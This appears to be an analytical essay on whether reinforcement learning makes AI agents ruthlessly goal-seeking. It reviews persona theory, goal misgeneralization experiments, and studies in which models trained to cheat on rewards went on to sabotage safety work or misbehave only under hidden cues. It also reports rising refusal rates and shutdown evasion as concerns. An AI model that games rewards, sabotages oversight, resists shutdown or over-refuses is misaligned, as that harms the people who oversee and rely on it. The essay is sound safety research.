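Consequence-blindness doesn't make a model's output harmless. A model that predicts schemers well will write a schemer's next move, though that move serves the character and not the predictor. Consequence-blindness also weakens as AI-written text enters the training data, because that text depends on what models like this one predict. And because it describes what training rewards, it doesn't guarantee how the resulting model works inside.

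The selection argument's first premise, that training strengthens whatever produced success, doesn't hold for pretraining, which trains a model to predict text. If people give up on a broken installation in one forum thread in ten, a model that predicts those threads well gives up equally often. Reinforcement learning that rewards working installations would push that rate toward zero, or toward the point where another attempt no longer increases the expected reward.

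### One character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) name and describe a common view that they say did not originate with them. On this view, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many different characters, much as a novelist must understand the people in a story. Post-training, meaning all later training, then selects and refines one of these characters, or personas, called the Assistant. People talking to an AI assistant are mostly dealing with this character, and its traits largely determine what the system does. In its summary for general readers, *persona selection model*, Anthropic adds that human-like behavior appears to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

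In a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This makes sense if the model was learning facts about a character it could then play. Marks and colleagues explain the spread of bad traits from narrow training in the same way, by asking what sort of person would behave as in the training examples.

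Other evidence comes from behavior that no reward seems to have encouraged. Anthropic's researchers started a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

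Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in language models' internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. Pushing the activity the opposite way made the models respond as though they were not AI systems. The same direction already existed in the pretrained versions, where it corresponded to helpful, professional human characters.

This is good evidence about where the Assistant comes from, but most of it concerns traits that did not affect the reward. A paperclip goal can survive post-training because hardly any training task gives the model a reason to mention or act on it. Working around a safeguard is different, because on some tasks the agent's success depends on whether it does so. Marks and colleagues also warn that current tools may be better at finding concepts learned in pretraining than concepts learned later, which would make their theory look stronger than it is.

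### Is there anything besides the character?

Even if the Assistant is real in this sense, something else in the network might also pursue outcomes. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from one in which the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off, to one in which the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

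The "router" view, an intermediate position, matters most for the selection argument. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for keeping users engaged. The model might learn a simple rule that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then steer toward engagement even though none of its characters had that aim. By Soares's definition, the system would want engagement, and someone who studied each character separately would miss this. The rule would probably be crude and might fail in unfamiliar situations, so Marks and colleagues expect any such goal to be predictable from the training.

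They also describe how a router that switches between characters could make a model deceptive without any character lying. In their example, one character, Alice, knows about events up to 2025, and another, Bob, only up to 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn a dishonest version of Alice, or it could switch to Bob when asked about them. Bob wouldn't be lying, because he doesn't know the answer.

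One reason Marks and colleagues give for thinking that the character might account for nearly everything is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. The evidence they cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch.

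The other reason is that reusing a character is the easiest way to fit the training. A pretrained model can already simulate people pursuing all kinds of goals, post-training mostly rewards what a helpful person might do, and gradient descent tends to adapt what is already there. Evolution similarly built wings, flippers and arms from the same forelimb bones. In the two-signal example, training likewise relied on whichever signal was already stronger.

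Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, compares training to a betting market in which many predictors bet on the next token. In this analogy, pretraining enriches the predictors that model human characters well and bankrupts most of the others. Post-training then moves money between predictors that are already rich, so a few examples of helpfulness can change behavior a great deal.

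An example with invented numbers shows how this could protect a human-like character, and when it would stop. Training can be treated as evidence about whether a human-like helper or an inhuman planner is producing the text. Initially, the helper has a probability of 1% and the planner one in a billion, so the helper is ten million times more likely. Examples that both would produce equally often leave that ratio unchanged, however many there are. But if the helper could manage only the fixed routine in the fifty-step task while the planner re-routed, the planner would be about 71 times as likely as the helper to produce each success. Four successes would then be enough to make the planner the more likely of the two.

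The calculation's structure is more useful than its conclusion. People re-route all the time, so a human-like character can too, and most successes are weak evidence about whether that character or something else produced them. Gradient descent also differs from updating on evidence, because a mechanism that is almost absent from the network may never grow. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the view of training as pure updating too strong. Still, the example suggests looking for tasks where the best available human-like character does much worse than something else.

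The strongest reason to doubt that personas fully explain goal-pursuing behavior is that reinforcement learning can create such behavior without any characters to draw on. Networks that started from random weights learned superhuman chess and Go this way, and the XLand agents learned their games this way too. Those systems had no persona to reuse, so they don't show what reinforcement learning does to a pretrained model that already has personas available.

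Tests on Anthropic's models have had mixed results. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a pretrained model would. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view, because a model with coherent aims should keep them when the formatting is removed.

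Another test points the other way. The researchers wrote a user message saying that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, a dice problem for heads and a script for poisoning a city's water for tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the trained model consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically gave each outcome about 50%.

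A pure predictor should treat a coin as fair, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. But there was no real coin, and the model had no obstacle to overcome. The result could reflect preferences in the model as a whole, a habit of predicting stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or an effect of the Assistant's traits on how the model writes other voices. Marks and colleagues conclude that their tests do little to distinguish these explanations.

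The researchers are uncertain about the effects of heavier reinforcement learning. They expect that scaling up post-training will give non-persona goals more opportunities to form, and that their argument may weaken because it relies on post-training teaching little new. Unfamiliar work, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings, might be hard to learn by adapting any character. But newer models' pretraining data includes descriptions of earlier AI assistants, which gives the models a more detailed character to build on. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the researchers' impression, which they didn't measure, was that their theory predicted behavior no worse than before.

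### Byrnes's case that the mildness won't last

Steven Byrnes's review of Soares's post left room for an AI that also cares about integrity, but he is much less hopeful about where training is heading. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences must have some way of finding the right actions, because random actions would almost never work. Byrnes thinks it could do this in only two ways in practice. It may have learned to do what skilled people do, or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfill them.

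He credits the first, imitation, for nearly all of today's language models' abilities, and also for their mild behavior, because the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless. The second, which he calls consequentialism, is ruthless by default. He says it turns an innocuous aim such as "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because training can penalize only the lies it detects. Humans are an exception because evolution gave them social instincts, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for an AI.

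In the comments, Byrnes tests imitation with a thought experiment. He asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would produce a new civilization's worth of science, as people did without outside training data. The models would need to keep some new ideas and discard others, and errors would pile up unless they chose based on what worked. Byrnes argues that after centuries of such selection, the influence of pretraining would be "diluted away". He concludes that either language models stay mild and never become superintelligent, in which case some other kind of AI will, or developers change them until they draw on the full power of consequentialism.

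A commenter raised two objections. The first was that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of how developers train language models, so older evidence that abilities come from pretraining may not hold for long. The second was that a good enough imitation of people ought to include the way they invent things. The commenter argued that humans also select ideas by results without becoming ruthless, so a model might start from human-like motives and keep them while it learned from experience. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would transfer to an entirely new subject.

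I find Byrnes's argument more convincing about the end state than about the path to it. If results select every new idea for a thousand years, pretraining is a poor guide to what remains. But the argument doesn't show how ruthless the system would be after a week or a year, and the sealed-box scenario doesn't specify what counts as "working". If the models in the box can punish cheating and check one another's results, selection could favor honesty in some matters. The dilution also applies only to traits that affect success. Byrnes would probably make the further claim that a capable enough system can get around most checks.

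Bostock has a similar worry, though he grants that the persona theory is roughly true. No superintelligence appears in the pretraining data, so a model trained to that level has no character to copy and must extrapolate. He divides a reasoning model's work into suggesting answers and choosing among them. In his example, a robot is making coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character won't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the suggestion if it came up. Reinforcement learning makes both steps more efficient at earning reward rather than at acting as the character would.

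He argues that people's values develop by a different process, so the result probably won't be what humans would become if they grew wiser. One reader answered that no sudden break occurs when a model becomes superintelligent. In the reader's view, the motives that post-training strengthened would mostly persist, so a bad outcome would more likely come from a character that had only pretended to be good. Both agree that training can change a character, but they disagree about whether the starting character limits the change.

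### Three factors

Neither Byrnes nor Bostock specifies how much reinforcement learning is too much. Alec Harris, in the essay *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* (May 2026), at least names what the amount depends on:

- the share of computation that goes to reinforcement learning rather than to pretraining and imitation,
- the length of the tasks,
- how much general problem-solving the tasks require.

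Longer tasks give an action's later effects more weight relative to its immediate merits. As tasks get shorter, Harris says, the agent comes closer to following rules about which actions are good in themselves. General problem-solving matters only because it carries a habit of attending to consequences from one task to another. The MONA experiments support the second factor, task length, although the effect there depended on how far ahead actions received credit for their results, not on the length of the task. The CoinRun and XLand results fit the third, general problem-solving.

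Harris thinks present models have some protection against being reshaped by reinforcement learning, because pretraining comes first and seems to teach more strongly, and because acting decently seldom lowers the reward much on a math problem. The earlier calculation about dishonest recoveries suggests that the last reason holds only for some tasks, so the amount of protection depends on how often misconduct raises the reward.

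He expects developers to use up the buffer, because agents that pursue outcomes are useful, including for improving AI, and a laboratory that holds back may lose its lead to one that doesn't. He thinks early signs would be modest, such as avoiding distractions during a task or logging in to a server before starting. These are hard to interpret, since a conscientious human employee does both.

### Compute, weights and words

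Few developers publish how much computation they use for reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, and the published figures differ widely. DeepSeek reported using about 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialized processor running for one hour) for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, less than 4% of the roughly 2.7 million used to pretrain the model it started from. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computation as pretraining.

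However, reinforcement learning's share of training compute is a poor measure of its influence on behavior. R1-Zero's mathematics scores rose very sharply during reinforcement learning, which used only a small share of its compute. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into producing attempts, but updates depend on differences between the attempts' rewards. A developer could therefore use half its compute on tasks so hard that every attempt in nearly every batch fails, and barely change the model. The share can also change for reasons unrelated to behavior, for instance if pretraining comes to need less compute.

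The number of updates needed also depends on how often the model showed the behavior before training. In the programming example, a model that retried 1% of the time at first would need about 340 average updates to reach 90%, roughly nine times as many as a model that started at 50%. A large share may therefore mean that training built something new, or that it took a long time to bring out something rare.

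Counting the weights that change can also understate how much training reshapes a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten models and left the rest effectively unchanged. Rounding may explain part of this, because training often stores each weight with about eight significant binary digits, too few to record a change of 0.1%. A few changed weights may also be enough to change behavior substantially. In the simplest version of the retry example, a single number separated a model that gave up from one that kept trying.

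Measurements of the models' internal concepts also suggest limited change. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that features specific to the post-trained model made up less than 1% of the total. Many concerned refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the format of the conversation. Even a tiny fraction of new features can matter a great deal in the situations where they are active, since refusing and not refusing are opposite actions.

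Byrnes cites Venhoff and colleagues (2025) to support his view that abilities come from pretraining, but what they measured is closer to behavior. They left a pretrained model's weights alone and adjusted its internal activity at selected moments so that it used reasoning steps typical of a model trained to reason. This closed up to 91% of the gap in mathematics scores between the two models while intervening on only 12% of the tokens. Training had apparently taught the reasoning model when to use certain steps more than how to carry them out.

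That result supports the claim that pretraining supplies the skills. It is less reassuring about behavior, because choosing when to use a skill is a large part of a disposition. Suppose two agents' records of a task are 5,000 tokens long and differ at only five tokens, one of which is the decision, after a permission error, to ask the user or to look for another way in. The records match on 99.9% of tokens, but a security team would care only about the five that differ.

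### Changing what the model read first

Another way to measure what pretraining contributes is to alter it and keep the later training the same. Tice and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models behave worse, while adding documents about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

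Marks and colleagues see this as support for adding good role models to the training data, which Anthropic has done in a separate stage after pretraining. They think it is especially useful for traits that few human or fictional characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off. That trait is directly relevant to the selection argument, whose worst case is an agent that works around attempts to stop it.

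But an effect that survives when a model is trained into a chat assistant may not survive a long run of outcome-based training. The retry model suggests which differences would last. Suppose two language models were pretrained on different text, so the first initially retries 1% of the time and the second 50%. They also differ by the same amount in how often they show some courtesy that has no effect on success, and a separate parameter controls each habit. Both then go through the same 340 average updates.

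| Habit | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying, before | 1% | 50% |
| Retrying, after | 90% | 99% |
| Courtesy, before | 1% | 50% |
| Courtesy, after | 1% | 50% |

Training nearly closes the gap in retrying, because the reward depends on retrying, but doesn't change the gap in courtesy. In a real network the two habits would share weights, so courtesy might increase or decrease too. Still, the example implies that stories about well-behaved AI will have the most lasting effect on conduct that doesn't affect the reward, and the least where misconduct increases the reward.

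Reinforcement learning may or may not directly affect whether a model accepts shutdown. If no training episode includes an attempt to stop the agent, the reward has no direct effect on that trait, and what the model read may largely determine it. If interruptions are common in training and an agent that avoids them finishes more tasks, the reward works against the stories the model read. A useful version of Tice and colleagues' experiment would give both groups of models the same long tasks, include interruptions that the agent could evade, and compare the groups at several points during reinforcement learning. It would also need a third group whose reward penalized evasion, to separate the effect of long training from the effect of the behavior it rewarded.

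## How behavior learned in training carries over to new situations

Whether a model's habits come from its reading or from its rewards, developers see them only in the situations they can set up. Premise 5 of the selection argument covers everything else, since it holds that what training strengthens will also show beyond the training tasks. Behavior can fail to carry over in three ways:

- The skill breaks down. The XLand agent had never met a place it couldn't leave, so it fell into a chasm and stayed there.
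- The skill survives but aims at another target. An agent gets past every obstacle in a new level and ends up somewhere nobody wanted it to go.
- The disposition appears only under conditions that resemble training. A model misbehaves when a request looks like a coding exercise and behaves well the rest of the time.

A system that becomes incompetent in new situations is evidence against the selection argument, but one that overcomes obstacles to reach the wrong outcome is not, because it is still steering robustly. Competent pursuit of the wrong outcome is also the more dangerous failure, since an incompetent system usually does less damage. If a disposition depends on particular cues, premise 5 is true in some situations and false in others, and a test without those cues won't detect the disposition.

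### Squirrels, breeders and proxies

Soares uses the example of birth control to argue that a system's target may differ from the one training rewarded. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he calls an exact match very unlikely and expects "a tangled web of correlates" instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the analogy in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement to their book. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so natural selection favored an urge to hide nuts. A squirrel could in principle hide them because it wanted descendants and foresaw the winter, but that would take a brain with concepts of winter, hunger and mating. The urge could evolve much more easily, but it is a crude substitute for a plan. The few studies on the subject suggest that squirrels leave more than 70% of the nuts they hide unrecovered. Similarly,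 beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves behavior right away. They think this is why chatbots flatter people, since users often rewarded flattery.

The analogy fits language models badly in one respect, because the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters before they could understand them, whereas a pretrained language model has concepts such as honesty and a user's welfare before it receives any reward. In the two-signal example, training relied on whichever signal was already strong, so it might rely on those concepts too. The analogy still fits well when pleasing users and helping them coincide in nearly all the training data, because the data then don't determine which one a model will aim at, however well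 it understands both.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, but a critic could say that developers are more like breeders, because they supervise the process and nobody supervised natural selection. Someone who wants a sheepdog that herds without biting can put young dogs among sheep and breed only from those that don't bite. Nobody tested early humans with contraceptives to see who still wanted children, but a developer can run the equivalent test on a model before releasing it.

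Breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs with breathing trouble, and breeders can select only on behavior that someone observes. The objection therefore holds only if developers can find situations that distinguish the intended target from the alternatives, include them in training and score them correctly. Experiments with game agents give some idea of how many such situations are needed.

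### The coin at the end of the level

In ordinary levels of the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end, so an agent earns the same reward whether it aims for the coin or for the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they tended to run past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

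An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

These agents may not have had "reach the end" as a goal either. Every level runs from left to right, so an agent that steers toward the end looks the same as one with a habit of moving right, like the mouse that always turned right in the corridor. Starting the agent on the far side of its supposed target would help to tell them apart. The experiment shows that competence carried over and the intended goal didn't, but it doesn't establish whether the agent steered robustly toward anything.

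The mistake was easy to prevent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and the agent then found the coin wherever it was in the level.

### Searching for the levels that separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues prevented the mistake by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, the smallest share they tried. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied what happens when such levels are rarer. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one.

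Domain randomization draws training levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average reward. The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret. A policy's regret on a level is the reward it misses there,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the policy and $V$ is its expected reward for the intended goal. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy's regret is greatest, and the policy trains on those.

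Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the two main theorems concern any policy within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of it. Suppose that the reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and that a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so it falls short by at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, maximizing the average reward doesn't rule this policy out. Under the regret objective, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on whatever levels the adversary picks. It must therefore come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on any mix of levels, including those it meets after training. (This assumes that the policy can see the whole level. A weaker version holds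 when it can't.)

For example, a mouse might train in mazes where the cheese is in the top left corner 99% of the time. If it always goes to that corner, it earns 99% of the possible reward. If the cheese is later somewhere else in 90% of mazes, the same mouse earns 10%. An adversary would have shown it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where it earns nothing and its regret is 1.

The theorem about average reward shows only that training could produce this mouse, while the simple policy-gradient model suggests why it might. Only the mazes with the cheese outside the corner push the mouse toward the cheese, so the average push is 100 times weaker than if every maze were like that. A mouse that initially chooses the cheese over the corner half the time would need about 1,300 average updates to choose it 90% of the time. A mouse that starts at 1% would need about 12,000.

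Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods in three simple maze games, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%.

| Game | Unintended goal | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys that open chests | Collect more keys than the chests require | About 10% |

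The experiments compared domain randomization with two adversaries, one that replayed the levels with the highest regret and one that also made small edits to those levels. In the corner game, every adversarial method produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The editing adversary did best when a separate program supplied the highest possible score on each level. With that information, it worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

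Usually nobody knows the highest possible score, so the adversary estimates it from the best score an agent has achieved so far. When chests are rare, agents seldom reach a high score by chance, so the estimates can mislead the adversary. In the keys game, the editing adversary with estimated scores did worse than domain randomization. If no training level was distinguishing, the adversaries could help only by creating one through their edits.

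The adversary does what the breeder does, but it searches systematically for revealing situations. This approach assumes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state, that developers can train in those situations and that the reward is correct there. Neither assumption is safe for a coding agent, because the reward favors the wrong target wherever the test suite has a gap.

### Goals left over from earlier training

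A language model goes through several kinds of training in sequence, and the earlier stages may affect what it learns from the later ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with agents that see a small maze as an image and earn a reward for reaching an object of a particular color and shape. Every agent trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for another 3 million. The researchers then placed 276 different pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each of the 108 agents went to first. Some pairs included colors and shapes that no agent had trained on.

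The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for how much an agent preferred each object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back. Training had not rewarded this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two goals. Shape generally mattered more than color. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

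To explain these patterns, Brown and Young assume that an agent values an object by adding up the values of its features, and that training raises the values of the goal's features until the total is high enough. In a simplified version, every feature starts at 0 and the total has to reach 4. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. A red diamond is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 each to red and diamond.

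| Feature | Red cross, then red diamond | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 2 |

In this model, the agent that trained on the red diamond last would still choose a blue cross over a blue diamond about 73% of the time. Because both goals were red, the later training strengthened the preference for red and added less to the preference for diamonds. If the second goal had been a black diamond, which shares nothing with a red cross, the preferences for black and for diamonds would each have reached 2.

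The full model has 57 adjustable numbers and predicted the preferences of 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects. A version that used only the last goal did worse. A version that used all the goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young also used one type of network and trained each agent only once. Their results are stronger evidence for the idea that old goals persist than for any particular prediction about order.

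Researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in language models. They first taught models different written specifications of values, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then generalized in line with its own specification in unrelated areas such as art, literature and transportation. Nobody could have predicted this difference from only the cheese examples and how well the models had learned them.

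### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

A language model can also carry over something broader than a goal. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They had trained the models to imitate prepared examples, so the result didn't show whether training on rewards could have the same effect.

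In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rewarding models for cheating on training tasks could lead them to misbehave in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiment. The models first trained on text containing facts about reward hacks, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that they could cheat on. They reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to show other misbehavior, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Golechha, Black and Bloom have since examined the question at the UK AI Security Institute, outside a commercial developer's training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

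MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced the spread of bad behavior to other situations. If the Assistant is a character, as the persona explanation holds, cheating with permission is much weaker evidence of bad character than cheating without it.

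This result complicates the selection argument. The update rule strengthens cheating whether or not the prompt permits it, so someone who knew only which actions earned reward would expect the same carryover to new situations in both cases. But what carried over depended partly on the instructions the model had when it earned the reward.

### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that several ways of reducing emergent misalignment can hide it instead. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

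The table shows the average rate of misaligned answers to a set of open-ended questions in three other experiments. In the first two, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In the third, it was a note that the user was preparing a class.

| Training | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
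| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful chat | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Further training on good examples reduced the problem much more than mixing them in did, but didn't eliminate it. The teaching examples had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so the size of the problem varies by model.

Inoculation prompts could become cues for misaligned behavior. Models trained to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" looked much better aligned without a prompt. But they gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, such as one asking for a truthful assistant. These prompts had no such effect on models trained to write secure code.

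These experiments used fine-tuning on examples, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts. To get closer to that, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under a prompt asking for them. When the same prompt appeared in testing, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Training models on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Anthropic's method may therefore leave less hidden misbehavior than the fine-tuning results suggest, but developers can't assume it leaves none.

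Misbehavior triggered by a rare cue is hard to find by sampling. Suppose one conversation in 200 contains the cue and the model misbehaves in 20% of those. Misbehavior then occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and a test on 1,000 random conversations has a 37% chance of finding none. Over ten million conversations, the model would misbehave about 10,000 times.

### Rewarding good behavior in one field

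Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behavior spreads in the same way. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk, and generated realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, which determined the reward. They trained one model using reinforcement learning, with these conversations as 5% of its training data. They trained a baseline model with the same amount of computation on ordinary training data alone.

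The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside the new dataset, by an average of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on three evaluations. Two further experiments help to explain the result:

- A third model's 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. On programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, its score for avoiding cheating was 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the baseline.
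- A fourth model trained on the same mixed conversations as the first, but its rewards were for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations the researchers compared.

The model trained with helpfulness rewards shows that the reward caused the improvement, not the subject matter alone. The model trained only on health conversations is good evidence for premise 5, because a disposition rewarded in one field appeared in others.

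Some of the change came from the model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The gains were smaller on 16 evaluations that drew on real user traffic, where it did better on 14 and improved by an average of 3.6 points. Those 16 matter most for judging whether the model had only learned to behave well when a prompt looks like a test.

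Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the trained model was harder to push into bad behavior. A prompt asking for harmful medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model also held up better when researchers fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. But the comparison model in that test had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

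The rewards in this study came from criteria applied to each response, not from the results of long tasks. The criteria rewarded openness to correction, so the model lost no reward by showing it. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks would have the opposite incentive if it could finish more of them by ignoring corrections, and nobody has shown whether the traits would persist under that incentive.

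### Predicting behavior from training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was higher than chance would produce, so the evaluations have something in common, but a model's score on one is a weak predictor of its score on another. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is honest in a few tested settings will be honest in others.

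As with the XLand agents, success in training better predicts how a model will handle new combinations of what training varied than how it will make choices training never offered, such as whether to go to the coin or the end of the level. Many aims can produce the same behavior in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking AI plausible should take seriously several similar motivations with different risks, such as wanting to be deployed. A model that wants a high score and a model that wants to be deployed would both do well in training, but only the first has a reason to cheat when cheating would raise its score but prevent its deployment.

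To test whether a model will break its limits to reach a goal, someone has to think in advance of a situation that would reveal it. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, including a capture-the-flag exercise with a faulty setup that leaves no permitted way to obtain the flag. The exercise shows whether a model will stop and report failure or break its limits to pursue the flag.
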